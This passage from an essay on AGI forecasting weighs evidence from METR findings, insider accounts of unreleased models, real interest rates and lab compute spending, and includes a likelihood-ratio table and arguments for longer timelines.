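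Evidence of how much AI helps with research is closer to what many forecasters want to know. After METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made what he called a strong update towards shorter timelines, because the speed-up was larger and growing faster than he had expected. He was taking METR's findings at face value, and others read the same trend differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have been benefiting from reinforcement learning a year late, rather than from AI that does research.

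### What staff think of unreleased models

Reporters can also ask insiders what they believe instead of inferring it from spending. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer thought the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models were far more powerful than the public ones.

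Employees have less reason than chief executives to exaggerate in this direction. Many own shares, which could lose value if their company withheld its best products. Some of what they said can also be checked, because one of the unreleased models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the sources were anonymous, and alarmed employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

The staff were mainly talking about safety, and a model can be dangerous without being AGI. Mills reports that internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. Even if every employee had said AGI was five years away, the likelihood ratio in the opening calculation could not exceed 1.6, because the employees might be wrong. Their descriptions of what the models can already do are more useful than their predictions.

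### The argument from interest rates

We can also infer beliefs from the financial choices of investors instead of managers. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that an approaching AGI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, and no reason if they expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases they would lend less and borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

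The argument uses a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + θg.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected consumption growth, and θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. ρ is people's impatience, which includes the chance that they will die before spending the money. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and expected growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If expected growth were 30%, the rate would be 31%.

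Investors need not be certain of AGI for it to raise interest rates. Suppose they see a probability p that, by the time a bond pays out in T years, AGI will have either made them so rich that the money hardly matters or killed them. The bond is then worth 1 − p times its former price, so its yearly return has to rise by about −ln(1 − p)/T. For a ten-year bond, a p of 10% adds about 1.1 percentage points, and a p of 30% adds about 3.6. When the three economists wrote, American long-term real rates were between 1% and 2%, and they concluded that markets did not expect AGI, safe or unsafe, within the next 30 years.

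This method has advantages over studying budgets. Bondholders do not need to think that any particular company will profit from AGI, and they have no rival laboratory to beat. But they have seen no unreleased models, and they may never have thought about AGI. Todd's scoring suggests that people outside the field expected too little, and investors may have made the same mistake. A few investors who did foresee AGI could not easily correct bond prices. They would have to bet against government bonds for years in an enormous market, and the bet would pay off when the money was least useful to them.

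Other critics question whether rates would rise at all. If the gains from AI went to a few owners, most workers would not expect to become rich. They might save more because they feared for their jobs, which would push rates down. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the formula, this would mean investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes, including extinction. Or the formula may leave out something important.

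A rise in real interest rates would also be hard to interpret now, because companies borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, and that alone can raise rates. A forecaster who treated the spending and the higher rates as two separate signs of AGI would be counting the same spending twice.

### Which observations deserve the most weight

The importance of any item of spending depends on how much more often believers would choose it than doubters would. The table ranks some examples, using the original assumption that insiders expect AGI with probability 0.8 if it is coming and 0.5 if it is not. The numbers in the middle column are guesses, and their order matters more than their size.

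| Observation | Times more likely if managers expect AGI | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A lab gives up large, certain profits to put more chips into research | 4 | 37% |
| A lab places a binding order for far more compute than its present growth requires | 3 | 36% |
| A company spends well above its own guidance, after allowing for higher prices | 2 | 34% |
| A company announces a plan, or signs a contract it can cancel | 1.1 | 31% |
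| A company spends what it had already told investors it would | 1 | 30% |

The first observation ranks highest because the choice makes financial sense for a lab that expects AGI soon but not for one that doubts it. Suppose a lab can either rent chips to a customer for a year for $2 billion or use them for research. The research is worth $5 billion to the lab if AGI is close and $500 million if it is not. Turning the customer away therefore gains the lab $3 billion if AGI is close and loses it $1.5 billion if it is not, so a lab that doubts AGI is close would rarely do it. Such a lab would lose much less by ordering chips that could serve either AGI research or a popular coding assistant.

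Binding commitments rank next because a company cannot quietly back out of them when its managers change their minds, but only the part that exceeds ordinary growth counts. Anthropic's contracts for 2029 rank lower than their size suggests because its revenue has to grow only 2.3-fold to pay for them.

Spending is most informative when it differs from company guidance, because the guidance is already public. If the four largest hyperscalers spend $730 billion in 2026, as they said they would, a forecaster who knew their plans learns nothing. If one of them announced twice the 2027 spending that investors expected, she would learn something, unless the reason was higher memory chip prices. Job postings belong near the bottom of the table, since labs advertise for much the same people whatever they expect. Managers' purchases of their own company's shares could rank higher, but they are better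 evidence that managers expect profits than that they expect AGI.

### Evidence for a longer forecast

A forecaster who shortens her AGI timeline when spending rises must be willing to lengthen it when spending falls. In the opening example, companies fail to spend heavily with probability 0.16 if AGI is coming and 0.25 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 0.64. Seeing them fail to spend heavily would therefore lower the forecast from 30% to 22%. That is about four times the change that heavy spending justified, because this outcome is much less likely than heavy spending in either case.

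The reason for a cutback would matter, as it does for an increase. A shortage of electricity or higher borrowing costs would slow progress without showing that managers had lost confidence. It would be much better evidence of doubt if a lab paid a large penalty to cancel compute contracts while it still had plenty of money and customers, or if it started renting its research chips to competitors.

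Direct measurements can also lengthen a forecast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared popular projections with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. One projection implied that by September 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. The OpenAI data implied about 12 minutes, and the Google data about nine. The gap had also widened, because the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October than projected.

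Critics replied that some of the tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible, and that Anthropic's models might be well ahead of the other two. The data also record what employees ask AI to do, which differs from a test with clear instructions. Even so, someone who relied on the projections should take this evidence seriously. If she thought such short tasks were twice as likely in a world where AGI is more than five years away, her forecast would fall from 30% to 18%.

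A return to the old rate of improvement in OpenAI's loss would also support a longer forecast, particularly if reinforcement learning slowed at the same time. A series of predictions by company leaders that missed their stated dates by years instead of months would support one too.

Safety delays are a reason to expect AGI somewhat later, because they hold up the work, but they don't show that managers doubt the technology. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. An outsider who saw only the lower spending on training might conclude that managers had lost confidence in the technology, even if they had slowed down because their models frightened them.
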